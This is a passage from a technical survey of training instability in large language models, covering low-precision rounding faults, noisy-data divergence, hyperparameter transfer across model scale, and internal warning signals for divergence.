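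where $x_i$ is the block's input for token $i$ and $\bar{k}_i$ is the average key, weighted by attention. Each term is a matrix of rank one. In the failing model, these matrices looked much alike across tokens and training steps, so the errors all pushed the weights in nearly the same direction. The sum of the $e_i$ was also consistently positive in the 100 steps Qiu and Yao examined before the explosion. Huang and colleagues put this in the form above: over $n$ samples, the repeated low-rank part grows like $n$ and the rest like $\sqrt{n}$.

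The bias arises as follows:

1. The software subtracts the largest score in a row before taking exponentials, so the top token gets a provisional weight of $e^0 = 1$. If two tokens tie, both get exactly 1.
2. Their values then enter the sum unchanged. The sum of two BF16 numbers of similar size often needs one more bit than BF16 has, in which case it falls exactly halfway between two BF16 numbers.
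3. In the affected features, nearly all values are negative. Tiny contributions from other tokens push the sum just past the midpoint, as in the −4.70399 example, and it rounds to the more negative neighbor. If the two values add up to a BF16 number instead, rounding only drops the tiny contributions, which is a much smaller error in the other direction.
4. The output is therefore too negative on average. The gradient $u_i$ is also negative in those features, so $\delta_i$ comes out too large.

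Interventions as well as correlations support this chain. Using FlashAttention in only the second layer reproduced the failure, and replacing FlashAttention in only that layer prevented it. Computing the output in FP32 for six of the layer's twelve heads also prevented the failure. When Qiu and Yao changed the softmax so that ties no longer give weights of exactly 1, the model trained for 600,000 steps without exploding. However, they studied one failure in one small model and do not claim that larger models fail the same way.

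### Rounding that drives attention logits up

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, found a related failure with the newer FlashAttention-3. Their 450-million-parameter model trained normally for 25 billion tokens. Its gradient norm then grew a thousandfold, and the loss ended 0.2 above that of an identical run with FP32 attention. When they froze the model at 33.6 billion tokens and recomputed only the attention backward pass of two layers in FP32, the gradient norm fell by more than a factor of 100, which means almost all of the measured gradient had been numerical error.

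Part of the error again came from $\delta_i$, but through a different rounding step. The rest arose later, when the software rounded $g$ to BF16 before multiplying it by the keys. For example, the row $(1 + \frac{3}{1024},\, -1,\, -\frac{3}{1024},\, 0)$ sums to zero, but BF16 rounds the first entry to 1 and leaves a sum of $-\frac{3}{1024}$. If all four keys have the same first coordinate, the query gradient should be zero in that coordinate. But if the shared value is 65,536, the gradient there comes out as −24 with the usual scaling for 64-dimensional heads. This error grows with the size of the keys.

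Chen, Dong and colleagues repaired the two errors one after the other:

| Attention arithmetic | Median error in query gradient | Typical attention logit, layer 11 | Final loss compared with FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-3 | 773% | 51,000 | 0.2 higher |
| First error repaired | 219% | 49,000 | 0.01–0.02 higher |
| Both repaired | 0.34% | 7 | Same |
| FP32 attention | 0.38% | 7 | – |

The second row shows that the loss can miss serious gradient errors. Training looked stable even though the query gradients in the affected layers were mostly error. Repairing both errors adds only 4.7% to the time per step. Qiu and Yao's released fix did not work here because its shift of the scores underflowed and training stalled.

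These runs differed only in their attention arithmetic, so rounding must have caused the growth in attention logits. Rounding may therefore also cause the large logits in some runs where engineers treat the logits as the root cause of divergence.

### Delayed divergence in the output layer

Adam also causes the output logits to drift, and rounding can make this drift harmful. Logits of 0 and 1 give softmax probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. If both logits drift down by 1,025, BF16 rounds both to −1,024. This erases the difference between them before the softmax is applied, so the probabilities become 0.5 and 0.5.

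Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues tested this by changing the precision of the output layer alone. They trained models with 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens, or about 122,000 steps, which is 28 times the compute-optimal amount. (Their 404-million-parameter runs lasted about 732,000 steps.) They counted a delayed divergence when three consecutive evaluations in the second half of training were at least 0.01 above the best loss so far. The table gives the number of failures among five random seeds, with dashes for combinations they did not report:

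| Output layer | Learning rate 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | – | – | – | – | 0 of 5 |
| BF16 with FP32 master weights | – | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| BF16 throughout | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

At the highest learning rate, the logits grew in the FP32 runs too, but none of those runs failed. In both BF16 settings, the rounding error in the logits rose by orders of magnitude before each failure. Together, these results are strong evidence that the drift causes failures through rounding error. A run can also be stable merely because it is short, since in runs of 4, 8, 12 and 16 billion tokens, the severe growth appeared only at the longer lengths.

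Computing the output layer in FP32 is the most direct fix, but it is slow because that layer contains one of the model's largest matrix multiplications. Training the layer by gradient descent with momentum is faster. This method lacks Adam's large steps for rare tokens, so it works better with a momentum coefficient of 0.99 than with 0.9, which makes the steps ten times larger when the gradient is steady. It prevented delayed divergence in all five seeds in both BF16 settings, but with BF16 throughout it ended at a noticeably higher loss than the z-loss or μ-centering.

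It is less clear how often this happens in practice, partly because the learning rates were deliberately high. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) observes that, among technical reports for open models, only those for models linked to Google discuss drifting output logits, and suggests that Flax, a Google software library, may introduce additional precision problems. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues used Flax, though they describe their mixed-precision setting as equivalent to the standard one in PyTorch, the more common library.

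### Training in eight and four bits

FP8 covers such a narrow range that software must rescale numbers before storing them. The simplest method uses one scale for a whole matrix, so a single outlier can cause small entries to be rounded to zero. *TWEO* (2025) reports an activation of 32,361 in a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters. Scaling that number down to 448 turns every entry smaller than about 0.07 into zero. Training with one scale per matrix collapsed at every model size from 124 million to 7 billion parameters.

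More careful methods work at very large scale. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes training a family of models with up to a trillion parameters in FP8, with QK-Norm to suppress outliers and continuous checks on rounding error. But FP8 can also fail late. *Apertus* (2025), which presents a multilingual open model, reports a switch to FP8 near the end of training the 8-billion-parameter version. Training ran 26% faster, and the loss immediately rose by only about 0.01. After 300 billion tokens the loss rose substantially, and the team rolled back.

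FP4 can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Small blocks of numbers therefore share a scale, with 16 numbers per block in NVIDIA's NVFP4 format and 32 in MXFP4. Many methods also apply a Hadamard rotation, which spreads outliers over their neighbors. For example, it turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). Rotating both factors of a product leaves the product unchanged.

NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens with a loss close to that of FP8 training. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues asked which parts of such a method are necessary. Their 8-billion-parameter model diverged after more than 300 billion tokens when every layer was in NVFP4, but it completed a trillion tokens when the last 15% of layers were in BF16. The training loss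 in that run was less than 1.2% above that of full BF16 training.

Smaller tests would not have revealed this, since a close variant of the method had worked on small models in short runs with no layers in high precision. Agrusa and colleagues also found that the ranking of methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker methods often looked better at first. They conclude that short tests can detect catastrophic instability but cannot show that a method will keep working in a long run.

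Whether bias is the main problem in FP4 remains unclear. Agrusa and colleagues got their largest single improvement from a change that included a less noisy way of keeping gradients unbiased. In *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware*, Cim, Arora and colleagues (2026) traced the trouble in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model mainly to rounding when calculating weight gradients. A fixed Hadamard rotation cured it but stochastic rounding did not, which suggests that bias was not the whole problem. The two groups used different formats and models, so both may be right about their own case.

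Low precision can also be wrongly blamed for divergence. NVIDIA trained the 550-billion-parameter *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) on 20 trillion tokens in NVFP4, keeping 16 of its 108 layers and some other parts in higher precision. Late in the run, training diverged. Engineers had restarted a copy in BF16 from the checkpoint at 16 trillion tokens, and it diverged in much the same way. NVFP4 rounding after that checkpoint was therefore not needed for the failure, although earlier rounding could already have harmed the weights. Similarly, *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* reports that switching to FP32 did not affect its jumps in the loss, whereas switching to Pre-LN and lowering $\beta_2$ prevented them.

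### Random tokens in the training text

Web text contains stretches of near-random characters, such as hash codes, which engineers have long suspected of destabilizing training. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* by inserting random tokens into clean text. They trained models of 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters for 20,000 steps, with 20 random seeds per setting. A run counted as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 consecutive steps. None of the runs on clean text diverged.

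Noise tokens drawn from a set of only five caused far more failures than noise tokens drawn from the whole vocabulary, which may explain why an earlier study that used the whole vocabulary found little harm. Whether the five tokens were common or rare made almost no difference. Inserting noise between the clean tokens was worse than overwriting clean tokens with noise.

Runs failed more often as noise increased. With 540 million parameters, none of the 20 runs failed when noise made up 30% of the tokens, and all 20 failed at 70%. Larger models were more likely to fail, mainly because they were deeper. Quadrupling the width of a ten-layer model changed the failure rate little, but a 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters failed in 15% of runs at only 5% noise. This fits the idea that disturbances compound over layers. However, Zhang and colleagues set the learning rate by a rule that corrects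 for width but not depth, so that rate may have suited the deeper models less well.

They also compared these failures with ones caused by high learning rates on clean text, choosing settings with similar failure rates. The largest attention logit at step 1,000 distinguished the two kinds of failure. With high learning rates, runs failed only in settings where this logit exceeded about 4,000. With noisy data, failures began at about 1,800, and the logit never reached 4,000 even when every run failed. The weights were also smaller in the noisy runs. An engineer whose run fails with a logit between the two thresholds would therefore suspect the data.

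The thresholds held for several model sizes and for mixture-of-experts models, but they are not universal. Wortsman and colleagues had found a threshold of about 10,000 at step 2,000, and Qwen2.5-7B works well with logits near 4,800. The noisy runs also used a learning rate roughly half as high, which by itself would keep weights and logits smaller. QK-Norm prevented every noise-driven divergence, even at 70% noise, so attention logits probably play a causal role in these failures too. Cleaning the data is still better, since noise raised the loss on clean tokens even in runs that did not diverge.

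### Same settings, different outcomes

Zhang and colleagues show four runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, all with 15% noise and differing only in their random seed. Two diverged, one had spikes but recovered, and one was stable. In the precision experiments, two of five seeds failed at a learning rate of 0.03. The seed sets the initial weights and often the order of the data, and small timing differences between processors can add variation. Qiu and Yao had to replay the exact sequence of batches from a failed run to reproduce their explosion reliably.

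Far from the border of stability, the seed hardly matters. When Agrusa and colleagues trained the same model three times, the final training losses differed by at most 0.06%. Near the border, the seed can determine whether a run fails, so a forecast based on the settings alone has to be a probability. If 40% of runs with a given setting fail, the right forecast for that setting is 40%. The outcome of one run can't confirm or refute this forecast, but it can be tested on many runs with the same forecast. If far more than 40% of them fail, the forecasts were too low.

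A high AUROC can hide this uncertainty. Seven of the 20 runs in the middle row of the precision table failed. Ranking all 20 by learning rate alone gives an AUROC of 0.97, because most pairs of a failed and a successful run compare a very high rate with a low one. But the ranking cannot separate the two failures from the three successes among the five runs at 0.03. An engineer choosing an ambitious learning rate is likely to be working near the rate where runs begin to fail.

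Estimating the probability takes many runs. If none of 20 runs fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, and 3 failures in 20 are compatible with anything from about 3% to 38%. Nobody repeats a full-size run 20 times, so the estimate has to come from smaller models or from measurements during the run. Such measurements can reflect the seed's effect, but Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that some uncertainty will remain. In the unstable settings with high learning rates, every run that diverged had exceeded the logit threshold by step 1,000, but so had some of the runs that did not diverge.

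## Predicting a large run from small ones

Training a small model takes little enough compute that researchers can run it to failure many times. Its failures help forecast a large run only if the large model fails in the same way, which was long in doubt. Teams reported instabilities in large models that did not appear when they trained small ones with the same settings. Wortsman and colleagues therefore raised the learning rate until small models failed too, then checked whether the failures matched those of large models.

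### Learning-rate sensitivity

Their basic tool is a plot of final loss against peak learning rate, with one curve for each model size. Learning-rate sensitivity condenses a curve into one number. Let $\ell(\eta)$ be the validation loss after training at learning rate $\eta$, $\ell^*$ the lowest such loss in the range tested, and $\ell_0$ the loss before training. Then

$$S = \mathbb{E}_\eta\left[\min(\ell(\eta),\, \ell_0) - \ell^*\right]$$

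The average runs over seven rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. The minimum caps the penalty for a diverged run at the loss of an untrained model, which is about 10.4 for their vocabulary of 32,101 tokens. Suppose two designs finish with these losses:

| Design | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.3 | diverged | diverged | 2.2 |
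| B | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 0.26 |

A and B reach the same best loss, but only B tolerates a badly chosen learning rate. Sensitivity should be reported with the curve of loss against learning rate, because a design that learns nothing at any rate has a sensitivity of zero.

Both logit instabilities appeared in small models. Without QK-Norm, two models a thousandfold apart in size diverged as their attention logits grew, and larger models failed at lower learning rates. With QK-Norm, a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained to a low loss even at a learning rate of 0.3. The output logits drifted in a model with only 2.4 million parameters at a learning rate of 0.1, and the z-loss fixed this. Remedies that engineers had developed for large models also worked on small ones, which is good evidence that the mechanisms are the same.

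Sensitivity still rose with model size even with QK-Norm. To find out why, Wortsman and colleagues added layers to models of width 512 and, separately, widened models with six layers. Depth raised sensitivity faster than width did, a pattern Zhang and colleagues later saw with noisy data. At the largest size, however, the deepened models had a lower loss than the widened ones. Increasing depth and width together gave the lowest loss and the most reliable extrapolation of loss. A longer warm-up reduced sensitivity, especially in the larger models.

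### A forecast and its confirmation

To predict a failure, Wortsman and colleagues recorded the largest attention logit in the first layer at step 2,000 of 100,000. Logits from much earlier steps were uninformative, and by much later steps the failing runs had already diverged. For each learning rate, they fitted a quadratic curve to these logits as a function of model size. Every run with a logit above about 10,000 had diverged. The curve for a learning rate of 0.01 would cross that level at the next model size, 4.8 billion parameters. They trained that model without QK-Norm and it diverged. Its largest logit was close to the predicted value.

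The match between the predicted and measured logit is more impressive than the correct prediction of divergence. The lowest unstable learning rate had been falling as models grew, so it would have been reasonable to expect failure at 4.8 billion parameters without any curve. This was also a single forecast, and it was of failure. Nobody tested whether a model would train stably if the curve predicted a logit just under 10,000.

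The logit threshold of 10,000 came from observing runs that failed, and a small model could have given only a rough estimate of it. In the 10-million-parameter network with forced logits, performance began to degrade at around 1,000, and by 10,000 the loss was worse than that of a model with no attention or feed-forward blocks. The threshold also does not hold for every run, since runs on noisy data failed below 2,000.

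In their second case, they looked for undocumented problems. The typical size of a gradient entry fell as models grew and as the learning rate rose, and at the largest size and rate it was close to $10^{-8}$, AdamW's default $\epsilon$. A weight whose steady gradient is that small moves at half its normal speed. The gradients probably shrink because the residual stream grows with the learning rate, which makes the final normalization scale them down more.

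They checked this on a 4.8-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3. Lowering $\epsilon$ to $10^{-15}$ improved the loss and prevented the gradients from collapsing, while raising it to $10^{-6}$ made training diverge. Molybog and colleagues' theory of dormant layers starts from the same condition, gradients far below $\epsilon$. This case is encouraging because nobody had to know about the failure in advance. It was enough to plot gradient size, an ordinary quantity, against model size and notice that it was approaching $\epsilon$.

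Both cases concern slow divergence. Wortsman and colleagues explicitly exclude fast loss spikes, and a smooth trend in logits or gradients does not indicate at which step a spike would occur.

### Carrying the learning rate to a wider model

The forecast above predicts whether a larger model will train stably at the same learning rate. Hyperparameter transfer instead scales the learning rate with model size, so that the base value that works best for a small model also works best for a large one.

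In ordinary networks, the best learning rate changes with width. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) reports that in a small image classifier, the best rate shifted by about a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192. The widest network performed very badly or diverged when trained at the narrow network's best rate.

Each unit in a network of width $n$ sums $n$ products of weights and inputs. The usual initialization is designed for independent random terms, but training updates are aligned with the inputs that produced them, so their contributions grow like $n$ instead of $\sqrt{n}$. Adam changes each weight by about the learning rate $\eta$, so one step can change the unit's output by about $n\eta$. Going from width 256 to 8,192 at the same $\eta$ makes that change 32 times larger.

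The maximal update parametrization, or μP, divides the learning rate of the hidden matrices by the increase in width, which cancels the factor of 32. It also lowers the output matrix's learning rate but leaves the embeddings' rate unchanged. It initializes the output matrix with a variance proportional to $1/n^2$ instead of $1/n$. It divides the attention logits by $d_h$ instead of $\sqrt{d_h}$, since trained queries and keys also become aligned.

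With these rules, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with settings tuned on a 40-million-parameter model beat the published results of GPT-3 at the same size. The tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model. Some settings, such as dropout and weight decay, do not transfer in this way.

The best learning rate can stay the same across model sizes and still be close to a rate at which training fails. Wortsman and colleagues found that μP kept the best learning rate stable across sizes but did not lower learning-rate sensitivity, and models without QK-Norm still failed at high rates. μP therefore predicts the best rate for a larger model, but not how far the rate can be raised before training fails.

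### Depth, batch size and length of training

Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, extended μP to depth with a rule called CompleteP. It multiplies the output of every block by a power of the number of layers $L$:

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + L^{-\alpha} f_\ell(x_\ell)$$

The residual stream stays bounded at initialization if $\alpha$ is at least 1/2. The two main candidates were 1/2 and 1. For both, the learning rate inside the blocks scales as $L^{\alpha-1}$, so one step in one block moves the stream by about $1/L$, and all the blocks together move it by an amount that doesn't depend on depth.

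Dey and colleagues argue for $\alpha = 1$ with a toy block that multiplies its input by two weights, $w_2 w_1$. If a step changes each weight by $\delta$, the product changes by

$$(w_1 + w_2)\,\delta + \delta^2$$

The first term is linear in the change and the second is not. The ratio of the second to the first is proportional to $\delta$, and therefore to $L^{\alpha-1}$. With $\alpha = 1/2$, going from 2 layers to 128 reduces this ratio by a factor of eight, so the deep model learns differently from the shallow one used to choose its settings. With $\alpha = 1$, the ratio is the same at any depth.

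In the CompleteP tests of transfer across depth, models with 2 to 128 layers were each trained on 300 million tokens. Only $\alpha = 1$, the CompleteP setting, kept both the best learning rate and the best initial weight scale from shifting with depth. At 1.5 billion parameters, CompleteP needed 11.8% less compute than μP alone to reach the same loss with 32 layers, and 34.4% less with 179. The version with $\alpha = 1/2$ needed about 20% more than μP with 32 layers and about 24% more with 179.

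The case against $\alpha = 1/2$ has since weakened. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, found that settings transferred across depth with either value of $\alpha$, and their largest model did slightly better with 1/2. They also noticed that the code released with CompleteP used one $\epsilon$ for all weights, contrary to CompleteP's own instructions. Dey and colleagues have since corrected the code. If this explains the disagreement, then whether the theory appeared to work depended on how $\epsilon$, a constant of $10^{-16}$, was set.

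Mlodozeniec and colleagues also added rules for batch size and training length. For the hidden weights, with $\alpha = 1$, the full set is:

| What grows by a factor of $k$ | Learning rate |
|---|---|
| Width | Divide by $k$ |
| Depth | Leave unchanged, but divide block outputs by $k$ |
| Batch size, with the same number of tokens | Multiply by $\sqrt{k}$ |
| Number of tokens, with the same batch size | Divide by $\sqrt{k}$ |

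Suppose 0.008 is the best learning rate for a model of width 256. For a model eight times as wide, with four times the batch size and 64 times the tokens, the rules give a learning rate of $0.008/8 \times \sqrt{4/64} = 0.00025$.

The edge of the stable region was harder to describe than the optimum. When they gave each kind of weight matrix its own learning rate, the learning rates at which training broke down differed by orders of magnitude between kinds and depended on one another. They found no simple shape for the edge that a standard statistical model could learn.

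Some large projects transfer settings without μP. For *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team tried a range of learning rates on small dense models, found that the best one fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of parameters, and extrapolated that trend to the flagship. For sparse models, the team counted only the parameters active for each token. Such a fit is easy to use, but it doesn't explain why the trend should hold beyond the model sizes used to fit it.

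### One loss curve for every size

Small runs can also predict the course of training. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, rescaled each loss curve to

$$\tilde{L}(x) = \frac{L(xT) - L_0}{L(T) - L_0}$$

where $x$ is the fraction of training completed, $T$ its full length and $L_0$ an estimate of the loss that no amount of compute could remove. They trained transformers with 10 to 80 million parameters on chess games and on images, each for the length that makes best use of its compute. The rescaled curves fell on top of one another, which they call collapse. With a decaying learning rate, the curves of different sizes differed by less, over much of the run, than repeated runs of one size do.

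A short calculation explains why. Suppose a model with $p$ parameters has loss $L_0 + t^{-a} + p^{-b}$ after $t$ tokens, in suitable units. Compute is proportional to $tp$. For a fixed amount of compute, the loss is lowest when $a\,t^{-a} = b\,p^{-b}$, so at the end of a well-planned run the two terms have the ratio $r = b/a$ whatever the model's size. Substituting this gives

$$\tilde{L}(x) = \frac{r\,x^{-a} + 1}{r + 1}$$

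and $p$ has disappeared. If the training length grows too fast or too slowly with model size, the terms lose their fixed ratio and the curves separate. Mis-scaled learning rates separate them as well. Qiu and colleagues saw this even among small networks whose final losses were virtually identical, which makes collapse a more sensitive test of scaling than the final loss.

Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, showed that language models trained in a realistic way can collapse too. Three things have to match across sizes: the shape of the learning-rate schedule, the number of training tokens per parameter, and the AdamW timescale

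$$\tau = \frac{B}{\eta\lambda D}$$

for batch size $B$, weight decay $\lambda$ and $D$ training tokens. Weight decay removes a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of every weight at each step, so the weights in effect average the updates of the last $1/\eta\lambda$ steps, and $\tau$ is that memory as a share of the run. The Llama 2 models differ in both $\tau$ and tokens per parameter, and their curves do not collapse. Bergsma and colleagues kept both fixed in their own family, Celerity, with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters, and most of its curves did.

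### Departure from the curve as an alarm

A run can be compared with the shared curve while it is still training. Its final loss is not yet known, so Bergsma and colleagues estimate it by choosing the value that best fits the run's loss from 25% to 50% of training to the smallest model's curve. Suppose this gives a final loss of 2.00, and the reference curve is at 1.06 after 60% of training and 1.04 after 70%. The loss should then be 2.12 at 60% and 2.08 at 70%. If it falls only from 2.12 to 2.11, the run still looks healthy on a plot, but its loss is 1.4% too high.

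In a Celerity run with 1.8 billion parameters, the loss visibly rose only after 90% of training. Comparison with the loss curve of a 500-million-parameter model showed that it had begun to drift at about 60%, just when the job restarted on a different allocation of machines. This timing suggested that the data were not the cause. Bergsma and colleagues tried different batch sizes, compared each result with the smaller model's curve, and traced the drift to a numerical fault in the code that computed the loss. The fault occurred only when each processor handled certain numbers of sequences at a time. After they repaired it and restarted from before the 60% point, the run followed the smaller model's curve.

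Used live, the comparison could have given a lead time of up to 30% of the run, far more than any monitor of ordinary logs has given. But this is one case, and the team seems to have used the curve mainly to date a fault it had already noticed. The first check also can't happen until halfway through the run. An alarm on training loss alone would also have gone off for some healthy runs. At the highest ratio of tokens to parameters, 234, the larger Celerity models left the curve late in training because they were fitting their training data unusually well, while their loss on held-out text stayed on course. Bergsma and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate.

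*K2-Horizon* reports the largest test of collapse. The K2 Team trained three dense models, with 3.7, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and a sparse one with 36 billion, on the same 22 trillion tokens. When the team divided each model's loss by its median over the last 1% of steps, all four loss curves followed nearly the same path.

The conditions were looser than those Bergsma and colleagues set. Because every model saw the same amount of text, tokens per active parameter ranged from about 680 to 5,800, and $\tau$ from about 0.10 down to 0.04. Collapse may therefore be more robust than they thought. It may also be easier to achieve at these ratios, because the loss drops early and then stays almost flat, and flat curves look alike once each is divided by its final value.

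The result confirms that successful runs share a curve, but it shows little about whether failing runs leave that curve early enough for an alarm to be useful. The loss can be divided by its final value only once a run is over, and the K2 Team plotted only the steps that led to the finished models, not the branches it abandoned. During training, the team's own monitor used fixed loss thresholds.

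The same idea can apply to quantities other than the loss. *Summer-22B* (2026), which describes a video model, uses μP to predict a range for the size of each layer's weights and updates, and treats a departure from that range as an early warning. It gives one healthy and one unhealthy example, which are too few to judge how often the warning is right.

### Where extrapolation breaks

Predictions from small runs are least reliable when the large run also trains for longer. μP was derived for a fixed number of steps, and *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) still lists longer runs as a major challenge. The rule of dividing by $\sqrt{k}$ corrects the best learning rate, at least for the one schedule that Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested, but it does not reveal instabilities that take time to develop. Wortsman and colleagues found that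 training for half or twice as long barely changed learning-rate sensitivity, but a fourfold range of lengths can still be too short to show a late instability. In the experiments on delayed divergence, severe logit growth appeared only in the longer runs.

New architectures need new scaling rules. QK-Norm uses the same learned factors in every attention head, so these factors do not scale like other normalization weights when a wider model gets more heads. Mlodozeniec and colleagues had to derive a separate rule for them. Learning rates often still transfer after such changes. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) reports that the same learning rate was best at widths of 256 and 1,024 for models that include state-space layers, an alternative to attention. In *DistP* (2026), which covers training in which several machines update their own copies of a model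 and periodically merge them, one rate remained nearly optimal from 4 layers to 64. But the hybrid models trained for only 2,000 steps, and neither study tested for failures late in training.

Low precision adds faults that depend on how the software and hardware carry out a calculation. The NVFP4 model that diverged after 300 billion tokens had passed short tests at small scale. The fault in Celerity's loss calculation depended on how many sequences each processor handled, so a small model trained on fewer machines might never have triggered it, even if its size and learning rate were well matched.

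Other failures have no small-scale version to measure. DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter model with hyper-connections ran normally for 12,000 steps before its loss surged, and the irreversible jumps in the chemistry models did not occur with fewer than ten layers. Raising the learning rate in a small model reveals only the failures that size and learning rate both make worse. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues more generally that small runs alone cannot establish that their results extrapolate, because testing this requires a larger run. Wortsman and colleagues did such a test with a 4.8-billion-parameter model, and the result supports the curve up to that size.

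Model size also does not always determine how stable training is. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* models were trained on identical batches in the same order, but the smaller one needed 43 rollbacks and the larger one needed 13.

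## Warning signals measured inside the network

Nobody could have known before training which of those two K2-Horizon models would need more rollbacks, but measurements of the network itself might give some warning. Engineers mostly watch the loss and the gradient norm. The stability monitor in OLMo-core, an open training library, counts a spike when either one exceeds its recent mean by a set number of standard deviations (*Source code for olmo_core.train.callbacks.stability_monitor*). Several research groups have looked for internal quantities that change sooner.

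### A risk score for the untrained network

Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling (RKSP) is the method with which Kim and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.995 before training. It treats each layer as one step of a dynamical system and approximates that step by a matrix:

1. Run data through the untrained network once, and record about 2,000 residual-stream vectors before and after each layer.
2. Subtract the mean and rescale, so that the incoming vectors vary equally in every direction.
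3. Fit the matrix $A$ that best turns the incoming vectors into the outgoing ones.
4. Compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ of $A$, the factors by which it multiplies its characteristic directions.
5. Find the share of eigenvalues with $0.90 \le |\lambda_j| \le 1.05$, and average it over the layers.

This share is the near-unit spectral mass. Computing it takes about three seconds per layer on one GPU.

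An eigenvalue near one means that a disturbance leaves the layer about as large as it entered. Kim and colleagues argue that if most directions behave this way, the noise from a high learning rate persists through the layers instead of fading. This argument is in tension with signal propagation theory, which recommends a gain near one. They acknowledge a trade-off, since a network that damps everything is stable but loses its signal. In their DeepNorm networks, every eigenvalue exceeded 1.05 and no run diverged, even though eigenvalues well above one should be more dangerous than those near one.

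The AUROC comes from 214 runs of small GPT-2-style models on a synthetic recall task. The model reads a list of key-value pairs, then a key, and has to return the matching value.

| Normalization | Runs | Diverged | Near-unit mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 25 | 0 | 0.16 |
| RMSNorm | 12 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Sub-layer normalization | 12 | 0 | 0.13 |
| DeepNorm | 12 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Post-LN | 69 | 0 | 0.66 |
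| None | 84 | 81 | 0.80 |

Every failure occurred in a network without normalization. A rule that ignores the spectrum and flags every unnormalized network would rank each of the 81 failing runs above the 130 normalized runs and tie it with the three unnormalized runs that did not fail. Its AUROC would be $(130 + 1.5)/133$, or 0.989, which lies inside the 95% confidence interval of 0.986 to 1.000 that Kim and colleagues give for RKSP. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence that the score would help an engineer tell a risky normalized network from a safe one.

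Avoiding divergence is also a low standard here. The normalized models answered only 1% to 20% of the questions correctly on average, while picking a value at random from the four listed pairs would score 25%.

The score has other weaknesses as a forecast. When read as a probability, it differed from the observed failure rate by an average of 0.28. Some designs start every block's output at zero, which makes $A$ nearly the identity and the near-unit mass close to one, yet these networks usually train stably. Kim and colleagues recommend ignoring the score for these networks until the blocks begin to contribute. The score's level also varies with the model and the data. In LLaMA-2-7B, which they profiled only after training, the mass ranged from 0.74 in the early layers to 0.61 in the late ones, far above the 0.16 in their untrained Pre-LN networks.

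The evidence that the spectrum affects stability is stronger. Koopman Spectral Shaping adds a penalty to the loss that pushes down eigenvalues above 1.05 and steers the share of eigenvalues near 1 towards a moderate level. In 24 runs without normalization at high learning rates, the penalty reduced the number that diverged from 16 to 3. With gradient clipping at the usual cap of 1, 14 runs diverged, and with each of three general-purpose penalties that had the same computing overhead, 11 to 13 did. Spectral shaping slowed training by about 11%.

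It also seemed to help Pre-LN language models with 25 to 125 million parameters on real text, where 11 of 72 runs diverged without it and 3 of 72 with it. At 350 million parameters, the number of diverged runs fell from 6 of 24 to 3 of 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A harder test of RKSP would check whether the score, computed at initialization, could have identified the 11 smaller Pre-LN models that diverged.

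### Stable rank and aligned layers

RKSP measures the network once, before the learning rate has had any effect, while the remaining methods measure it during training. In *MSign*, Ren, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied a failing model with 5 million parameters, 24 layers and a residual stream only 48 numbers wide, and found two changes before the collapse.

The first was a fall in the stable rank of the weight matrices. For a matrix $W$ with singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$,

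$$\mathrm{srank}(W) = \frac{\|W\|_F^2}{\|W\|_2^2} = \frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{s_1^2}$$

A matrix with singular values 1, 1, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 4, while one with singular values 2, 0, 0 and 0 has a stable rank of 1. Both have the same Frobenius norm, but the second can stretch a vector twice as far. At a fixed Frobenius norm, the largest singular value is inversely proportional to the square root of the stable rank.

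The second change was that the Jacobians of neighboring layers became more aligned. Alignment is the cosine between the output direction of the signal that one layer stretches most and the input direction that the next layer stretches most. Farid's measurements in Pythia-160M suggest that ordinary training reduces this alignment, since the gain of the whole stack fell further below its upper limit as training went on.

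Ren and colleagues combine the two changes into a lower bound. If every layer's Jacobian has a largest singular value of at least $M$ and neighboring layers have an alignment of at least $a$, then

$$\|J_L J_{L-1} \cdots J_1\|_2 \ \ge\ \frac{(aM)^L}{a}$$

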